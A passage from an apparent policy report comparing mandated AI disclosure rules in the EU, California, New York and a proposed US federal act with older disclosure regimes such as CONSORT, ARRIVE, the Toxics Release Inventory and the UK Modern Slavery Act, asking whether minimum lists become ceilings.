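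Similarly, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, published after the EU duty began, described the training data in a paragraph of broad categories, including data from its own workforce and AI-generated data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised major providers for failing to meet even the template's "reduced transparency standard". Google has since published a summary covering the whole "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", including Gemini 3 Pro, so it is hard to tell which data went into which model. The lab graded the summary C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

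In both cases, the EU rule added structure and a few facts, and there is no clear sign that it replaced existing disclosures. Anthropic has updated its notice on model training rather than withdrawing it, and its system cards are still long. The test for crowding out described above cannot be run until the index covers the period since August 2026.

The rule clearly increased disclosure by companies such as Midjourney, which had disclosed almost nothing, though the result earned only a D for transparency. The worked example with costly disclosure predicts such an increase.

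### Why companies write so little

The reason companies give most openly for withholding details is competition. xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals which data to collect. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the early California filings as closely following the statute's "high-level summary" wording while leaving out details companies consider competitively sensitive.

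This argument is strongest for the mix of data and the names of unusual private datasets. The EU template doesn't require companies to disclose the mix, and it requires the names only if they are already public. The argument is weak for items such as the version of Common Crawl. It also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the name of its crawler, which website owners need to block it.

Copyright lawsuits probably explain more. The Commission says it wants the summaries to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so listing domains would also identify potential claimants. AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. In December 2025 OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, argued against another California proposal, which would have made developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training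 data. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that Gray pointed to the company's growing collaboration with news organisations.

Companies may also lack the information needed for the summary. Blankvoort and colleagues note that completing it well requires accurate records of the datasets, and they advise providers to say when information is unavailable. The Commission allows providers of older models to do this if they explain the gap.

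### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California in December 2025, shortly before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and would take its trade secrets without compensation. The state treats the summaries as factual information about a product, which it can require more easily. Its lawyers told the appeal court that the law serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

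On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's lawsuit continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction. Bernal thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, so he applied a less demanding constitutional test than xAI wanted. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract. xAI would have had to show that the information it must publish qualifies as a trade secret, which is difficult without knowing how much detail the law requires.

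xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of public access to information about AI systems. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and the appeal concerns only the temporary block, so the main constitutional questions will still be open afterwards.

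California's defence of AB 2013 may weaken the law in practice. The state's lawyers say that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. If the state wins because the summaries are so general, it will have a harder time telling OpenAI later that 270 words are too few. A ruling that allowed more detailed requirements would leave the state freer to act, but the statute would not oblige it to.

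## Does a minimum in one law limit what other laws ask?

Legislators, like companies, can treat a minimum list as enough. They may copy another government's list because that is quicker than drafting one, and add nothing to it. Companies may lobby for the same list everywhere so they only have to fill it in once. A higher law may also pre-empt additions. US laws on the most advanced AI models now offer examples of all three. California passed the first such law in September 2025, New York rewrote its own to resemble it, and members of Congress have proposed a national standard that would override both.

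### Floors and ceilings in US law

Federal law can set a floor and let states require more. The WARN Act, for example, requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York's version covers employers with at least 50 workers and requires 90 days' notice. An employer that gives 90 days' notice meets both requirements.

Food labelling provides an example of a ceiling. In July 2016 Vermont began to require a printed label on genetically engineered food. Later that month, a federal law barred states from keeping their own labelling rules and set up a national disclosure scheme that let manufacturers use a scannable code instead of a printed label. The ban on state rules took effect at once, but manufacturers did not have to follow the national scheme until 2022, so neither rule bound them for more than five years.

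### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his description of it as a blueprint for other states. The act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, over 160 times the number AI21 reported for its 2024 model. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

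California's *SB 53* requires these large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company.

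Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Seven of the required items are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. All of this can go in a system card, so a company that already published long cards had little to add. The report does not have to cover training data, energy or computing power.

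SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices but sets no standard for them. A developer that rarely hires outside assessors could probably cover that topic by saying so. But it must then follow its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Promising more than the law requires therefore gives the state more to enforce, so developers have a reason to promise little.

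### How developers responded

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law, so at that point SB 53 had added a document without replacing any.

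Two months later Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy by removing a promise to pause developing models whose safeguards were not ready. It also added regular public reports on risk. It explained the removal by saying that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, a reason unrelated to SB 53. Readers got more information about a weaker commitment, and counting disclosed items would make this look like an improvement.

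In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required extra protections against misbehaviour once a model's hacking abilities reached a "high" level, and that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the protections were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods.

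Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the group's reading has no legal force of its own. Whoever is right, the dispute depended on a sentence that OpenAI could have left out. A company lawyer who followed the dispute would probably advise shorter and looser frameworks.

### New York before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that text similar to California's replaced much of the original. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

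| Item | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers with over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as the final RAISE Act |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
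| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Published safety plan | A safety protocol | A framework on ten topics, "in detail" | A framework on ten topics |
| Published report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
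| Filing with the state | No ownership statement | Owners, contacts and a share of the running costs | No ownership statement |

New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut its fines by 90%. According to MultiState, the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Copying California's SB 53 does not explain the missing whistleblower protections, because ZwillGen (2025) lists them among that law's main requirements.

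The amendments mostly increased disclosure requirements. The June version required companies to keep records of their tests, while the final version requires large developers to publish summaries of the results. Developers below the revenue threshold must now publish the basic report too. Moving towards California's law therefore weakened New York's control over what companies do but increased what they must publish.

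New York also kept or added several provisions that California lacks. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and from 2028 that office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. Those recommendations could lead to a longer version of SB 53's framework list in New York, though the legislature would have to agree.

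Two of the act's clauses address problems that have come up with other lists. A company that blacks out part of a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, much as CISA wants SBOM authors to mark information as withheld. The act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption lowers the legal risk of volunteering something that later turns out to be wrong.

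### The federal executive order

In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order followed on 11 December. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws.

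The order sets no disclosure standard, and a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. States can still require more disclosure than California does if they accept the risk of a lawsuit or lost funding. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a more direct method, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

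In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, including AB 2013, California's training-data law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so broad.

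The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments, narrowed the pre-emption, and introduced the bill on 23 July as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Section 9 is a ceiling in those areas, with no end date. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as its targets. The word "new" might let California argue that SB 53 survives because it is older, but the summary makes it plain that the sponsors intend to pre-empt it.

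States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set terms for the AI systems their agencies buy. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because section 9 covers disclosure about training only where it relates to catastrophic risk.

This ceiling is low for some items but not others. The federal list of framework topics has nine entries to New York's ten, with no separate entry for safeguards or the risks of internal use. It requires only "information relating to how" the developer handles each topic. But the bill would also require large developers to have a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, which neither state requires. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The bill counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas New York counts it only if it leads to death or injury.

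The bill also covers a different group of companies. It defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. A start-up with $2 billion in AI spending and $100 million in revenue would have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under either state law. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish one under both state laws but not under the federal bill.

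The list could grow without another act of Congress. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so regulations could only reduce the number of companies covered.

The timing resembles that of the food-labelling law. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but section 9 has no delayed start, so California and New York could lose the power to enforce their own framework rules months before the federal ones applied.

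None of this is law yet. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. For now, any state may require more than California does.

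### One standard or several?

Companies and the bill's sponsors want uniform rules mainly to reduce costs. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

So far, the work saved on published documents looks small because the two states' lists are compatible. A developer that describes the ten topics in detail and puts its test results in a system card can satisfy both states with one set of documents. The duplicated work comes from separate filings, New York's fee and ownership form, and a second regulator that may interpret the same words differently. That work would grow if states defined the same item in incompatible ways, as the G7 and CISA did with dependency relationships.

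Uniform rules could also make reports easier to compare, but a common list of topics helps little when each company sets its own danger thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary prescribe report formats, which would probably help readers more than pre-emption would.

The case against a national ceiling is that it stops states from trying out their own rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected to the June draft, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. The audits, for example, appeared in drafts of the RAISE Act, were dropped from the final version, and are now among the strictest parts of the federal bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, cited both the audits and the narrower pre-emption as reasons for confidence in the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

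However, it is hard to learn from differences between state rules for frontier developers. Almost the same companies will report incidents to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. They will probably prepare one report for the shorter deadline, so nobody will be able to tell which deadline produces better reports. Using one report would also let the strictest state influence what the whole country learns, and a ceiling on state requirements would remove that influence.

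New York's record suggests that opponents of pre-emption may overestimate how far states would go on their own. The state gave up its ban on dangerous releases and its larger fines even though no federal law prevented it from keeping them. A federal ceiling would certainly take away states' chance to correct a weak federal rule. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review is meant to keep the rule current, but it depends on an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and OMB needed only one memorandum in January 2026 to drop the software attestation that an earlier administration had required.

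## What happened under older disclosure rules?

The binding AI disclosure lists are too new to show whether they become a ceiling in the long run, since the oldest has applied only since August 2025. It would take years to see whether companies disclose only what a list requires and whether lawmakers fail to update it. Four other disclosure regimes have longer records: company financial reporting, checklists for scientific papers, the US Toxics Release Inventory and the UK Modern Slavery Act. Researchers studying the first two have also used control groups and, in a few cases, random assignment.

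### Required news and voluntary forecasts

Public companies must publish accounts and certain other news. Many managers also volunteer forecasts of the coming year's profits, known as guidance. These forecasts are dated and easy to count, so accounting researchers have used them to test whether required disclosure crowds out voluntary disclosure.

Public companies in the United States report important events on Form 8-K. In March 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added new types of event to the form and set a four-business-day deadline for most filings, according to Mondaq. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, found that companies gave less guidance where they filed more 8-Ks, and that this relationship grew stronger after the expansion. They also found that more filings tended to go with falling profits before 2004, but that this link weakened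 afterwards. They conclude that companies had started to use the 8-K for general news as well as bad news, and so had less reason to issue guidance.

This is crowding out, but investors may have lost little. News that moves from a voluntary forecast into a required filing still reaches them, and under a legal deadline, so the number of forecasts could fall even if investors knew as much as before. The study's design also leaves room for other causes. The SEC changed the form for US public companies in general, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to show how guidance would have changed anyway. The change was also one of several reforms that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

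Li and Yang (2016), in *Mandatory financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, had a better comparison and found the opposite. They studied International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the common accounting rules that the EU and many other countries now require listed companies to use. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared the change among companies that came under the rules with the change among companies that did not. After adopting IFRS, companies became more likely to publish earnings forecasts and published them more often. The increase was larger in code-law countries such as France and Germany, where Li and Yang think companies had previously had weak reasons to disclose and were catching up. Ng, Tsang and Yang also found more forecasts after IFRS adoption, and the change appears permanent.

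A third group of studies examines whether required accounts make voluntary statements more believable. A manager's profit forecast may be wrong or dishonest, but a year later an auditor checks the actual figure. Managers who expect that check have a reason to forecast carefully, and investors have a reason to believe them. In *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) found that companies that paid higher audit fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts.

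Companies choose how much to spend on audits, however, so one that already plans to forecast a lot may buy more auditing. In *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, Frankel, Kalay and colleagues avoided this problem by studying clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Those companies had to change auditors, and afterwards they forecast more often. But they may also have had an unusual need to win back investors' trust, which would raise disclosure by itself.

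These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies all count managers' forecasts as the voluntary disclosure but look at different required disclosures. An 8-K is filed within days and can contain the same news as a forecast, so it can replace one. Audited accounts come out after the year has ended, so they can confirm a forecast but can't replace it. Similarly, in the worked example of costly disclosure, a label crowded out detail only if buyers could infer one from the other.

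Gu, Ng and Tsang (2019) found that better enforcement of IFRS strengthened its effect on mandatory disclosure and weakened its effect on voluntary disclosure. Perhaps investors who can trust the required figures ask managers for fewer extras.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a required safety summary published on a model's release day could displace part of a voluntary system card, because both give similar information at the same time. A later independent audit would be more likely to make the voluntary claims worth publishing. The audit comparison is shaky, though, because Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010) warned against extending their result to non-financial disclosures, which are harder to check against a later outcome. Investors can check a profit forecast within a year, but there may never be an outcome that tests a developer's statement that a model is unlikely to help attackers.

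### Medical journals that endorsed a checklist

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. A group of trial researchers and journal editors published it in 1996 because many reports left out facts that readers needed, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. More than 600 journals had endorsed it by 2012. Endorsement ranges from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a requirement that authors submit a completed checklist.

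*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review that pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures of completeness. Endorsing journals did better on 25, and five of those differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

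| Item | How much likelier endorsing journals' trials were to report it adequately | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers hid upcoming assignments from staff enrolling patients | 81% | 25% to 161% |
| How they chose the number of patients | 61% | 13% to 129% |
| How they generated the random sequence | 59% | 38% to 84% |
| Scientific background | 7% | 1% to 14% |
| Who was eligible for the trial | −5% | −44% to 62% |

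The fifth significant result was the total score across items. The rules were useful as a minimum standard because the biggest gains were on technical points that authors could easily forget, while almost every author already wrote an introduction.

This evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals at random, and journals that endorse CONSORT probably already have stricter editors. Three of the five people who wrote the summary lead the CONSORT group. The summary also reports no evidence that endorsement hinders complete reporting, but the evaluations scored only items on the checklist. If authors had cut other useful material to make room for those items, the evaluations would have missed it.

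### Asking for a checklist without reading it

The ARRIVE guidelines list what reports of animal experiments should include, as CONSORT does for trials. By 2020, ten years after their publication, more than a thousand journals had endorsed them. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (2018) compared papers on anaesthesia, pain relief and animal welfare in journals that supported the guidelines with those in journals that did not, and found no significant difference in fully reported items.

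Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) then tested a stronger measure in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. They worked with the journal PLOS ONE, which received 1,689 eligible manuscripts between March and June 2015. For a random half, the journal told authors they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page that addressed each item, before their paper could go to review. It asked a second time if they did not send one. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the study. Trained assessors then scored the 672 accepted papers on the 38 parts of the guidelines, without knowing which group each paper came from.

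No paper in either group reported everything. The typical paper in the checklist group covered 39.5% of the relevant parts, compared with 36.8% in the control group, or roughly 15 parts instead of 14. Only one part improved significantly. Details of how the animals lived, such as food and lighting, appeared in 74.1% of checklist papers and 52.1% of control papers. Laboratories already know these facts and can add them in a sentence. Most other parts rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance, so the checklist may have raised reporting slightly overall. Papers in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six in the control group.

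About 91% of authors in the checklist group submitted a completed form, so refusal does not explain the result. Nobody at the journal checked the forms against the papers.

*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a 2023 nationwide study of published animal experiments, examined 250 papers from 2018. Eighteen claimed to comply with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines, but none came close. Three of the papers included a completed checklist, and the answers did not match the text. The security attestations of US software suppliers also relied on the signer's word.

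### When somebody checks

From May 2013, the Nature journals required authors of life-science papers to complete a checklist of about ten items during revision, when their papers were close to publication. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) looked at four points: whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, hidden the groups from whoever measured the results, calculated how many animals they needed, and excluded any animals. Authors only had to state whether they had done these things.

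None of 203 papers on live animals covered all four points before the change, and about one in six did afterwards. The share in similar papers from other publishers stayed at about one in 170, so a general improvement in science cannot explain the rise. In the PLOS ONE trial, eight of the 672 papers covered all four points, and five of those eight were in the group that received no checklist.

The Nature study was observational, and the journals differ from PLOS ONE in more than their checklists. In *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020) attribute the better results elsewhere to shorter checklists and more follow-up by editors.

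A small trial at the journal BMJ Open tested whether checking papers against a reporting checklist makes them more complete. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, took 24 manuscripts that had all been submitted with a CONSORT checklist. For a random 12, a researcher compared the paper with eight core items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing, which took 87 minutes a paper. Revised papers in that group reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, against 5.7 in the other. The sample was small and came from one journal, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that never came back because the journal rejected them. Still, both groups had filled in the checklist, and only the group whose papers were checked improved much.

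### A pollution register that grew, shrank and grew again

The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the chemicals that industrial plants release or manage as waste. Congress created it in 1986 and wrote an initial list of more than 300 chemicals and 20 chemical categories into the statute, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document *Hazard Information on Toxic Chemicals Added to EPCRA Section 313*. The EPA runs the register and can add to the list. Its *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program* records most of the later growth.

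| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Plants start to report how they manage waste, under a 1990 law |
| 1995 | 286 chemicals join the list |
| 1998 | Seven more industries must report, including mining and electric utilities |
| 2000 | Thresholds fall for chemicals that persist and build up in the body |
| 2001 | Thresholds fall for lead |
| 2011 | 16 likely carcinogens join the list |
| 2020 | 172 PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, join by act of Congress |
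| 2022 | EPA adds 12 chemicals |

EPA notes that the 2022 addition followed a petition from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, so people outside government can start a change to the list. Advocacy groups had also pushed for the 1998 expansion. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) complained that the register gave "an incomplete picture" without industries such as utilities and mining.

The list also shrank once, in December 2006, when EPA let more plants file a short certification, Form A, instead of the detailed Form R. Before then, a plant could use Form A for a chemical if the total it released, recycled, burned for energy and treated was no more than 500 pounds a year. EPA raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases, and allowed Form A for some persistent chemicals for the first time, if the plant released none of them.

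EPA (2009) later estimated that returning to the long form would cost industry about $7.4 million a year, or $538 for each of 13,708 forms. It also estimated that if every eligible plant had switched to the short form, 557 zip codes would have lost all their detailed reports and another 3,689 would have lost some. The missing reports would have covered about 5.7 million pounds of releases, which is small beside the nearly 5 billion pounds that plants reported nationally in 1988, but residents of the 557 zip codes would have lost all the long form's detail about their local plants.

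Congress reversed the rule in March 2009 with a spending act that barred EPA from using any money to implement it. EPA restored the old thresholds the next month.

EPA called its 2006 rule the Burden Reduction Rule, and the Office of Management and Budget also complained of burden when it dropped software attestations in 2026. EPA, however, published figures for what the public stood to lose, which opponents could use to argue against the rule.

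The register shows that a minimum disclosure requirement can keep expanding for more than thirty years. It does not show whether plants disclosed more than the law required, because nobody has to record that. Its totals can also change because the set of reporting industries changes. Reported waste first passed 30 billion pounds in 1998, the year the seven industries joined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index similarly moved when its list of companies changed.

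### The UK's modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on slavery in their operations and supply chains. In it, a company need only describe the steps it has taken, or state that it has taken none. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. The Act also lists six topics that a statement "may" cover, including supply chains, risks and staff training.

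In 2019 an independent government-commissioned review reported that an estimated 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all and that some others treated the duty as a box-ticking exercise. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the Act sets no fines for a late or empty statement. In 2020 the government promised to make the six topics compulsory, but they were still optional when the Home Office issued new guidance in March 2025.

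That guidance divides its suggestions for each topic into two levels. Level 1 is for companies starting to report, and level 2 is more detailed and is for those further along. The guidance does not change the legal duty, so a company can still comply with a statement that meets neither level.

### What the improving regimes had

| Regime | Who uses the information | Who checks it | How the list changes | Record |
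|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Investors and analysts | Auditors and regulators | New rules and standards | Required items grew, and voluntary forecasts fell or rose depending on the rule |
| CONSORT | Doctors and reviewers of evidence | Some journal editors | Revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025 | Fuller reports in endorsing journals, still incomplete |
| ARRIVE | Other scientists | Rarely anyone | Revision in 2020 | Little improvement from the first version |
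| Toxics Release Inventory | Residents, campaigners and officials | EPA | Congress, EPA and petitions | Long growth, with one reversal |
| Modern Slavery Act | Campaigners and some investors | Nobody routinely | New guidance, same legal duty | Many missing or thin statements |

We cannot prove what causes improvement by comparing five regimes, particularly because they differ in so many ways. The table is most useful alongside the trials.

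In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when the disclosers notice and respond to those decisions. They also thought disclosure rules tend to decay, because a few companies bear the costs and resist, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people who have little reason to organise. Rules last where organised users defend them. The pollution register fits this pattern well, since it had campaigners and petitioners, and Congress reversed the 2006 weakening of its rules. Modern slavery statements have campaigners too, but shoppers and suppliers rarely make decisions that depend on the statements.

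The evidence is strongest for having someone check papers against a checklist, because the results of the PLOS ONE and BMJ Open trials point the same way. Most of the improvement journals got from checklists seems to have come from this checking.

The evidence for scheduled revision is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *CONSORT 2025 statement* that reporting guidelines lose their value unless their owners update them, but the gaps between CONSORT versions have lengthened from five years to nine and then to 15. The latest version adds seven items, including data sharing and how researchers assessed harms, and drops one, for a total of 30. The pollution register grew at irregular intervals, whenever Congress, EPA or a petitioner acted. Both had somebody with the authority to change the list and people asking for changes.

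The CONSORT group also gave no one a veto. It surveyed 317 people on the proposed changes and discussed the results with 30 experts. It treated polls as advisory and set no formal threshold for consensus. Working without vetoes may be easier when no government has to sign the list.

Graded levels are the least tested of these features. In 2020, Percie du Sert and colleagues split the ARRIVE guidelines into a minimum set, the "Essential 10", and a recommended set of 11 more items for journals to add over time. The split was meant to make the minimum short enough to check. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors*, a 2025 review, scored 297 mouse studies against the Essential 10. Only five fully reported sample size, and none fully reported its criteria for including and excluding animals. The review doesn't compare reporting before and after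 the split, so it can't show whether the split helped.

Levels could also create the ceiling they are meant to prevent, if companies treat the lower one as good enough. They would work better if readers could see which level each company had reached, because the companies at the top could then point to their level. ARRIVE does not label papers in this way. Lobbying is another risk, as the pollution register's two forms show, because it can move the line between levels without changing the list itself.

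*More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argues that mandated disclosure mostly fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right items, companies explain them well, and people read, understand and use the result, and at least one of these steps usually goes wrong. Lawmakers tend to respond by requiring still more disclosure, which people then ignore. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would therefore object to counting a longer list of required items as an improvement, since its growth may be a symptom of failure.

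Their main examples are ordinary people facing loan documents, medical consent forms and privacy policies. The regimes above, like most AI documentation, depend more on professional readers such as analysts, editors and campaigners. The objection is harder to dismiss where checking is scarce. At Blanco's rate of 87 minutes for eight items, checking one paper against all 30 CONSORT items would take more than five hours. Drafters who lengthen a list without paying for anyone to check it are likely to get the PLOS ONE result, where nearly every form was complete but the papers changed little.
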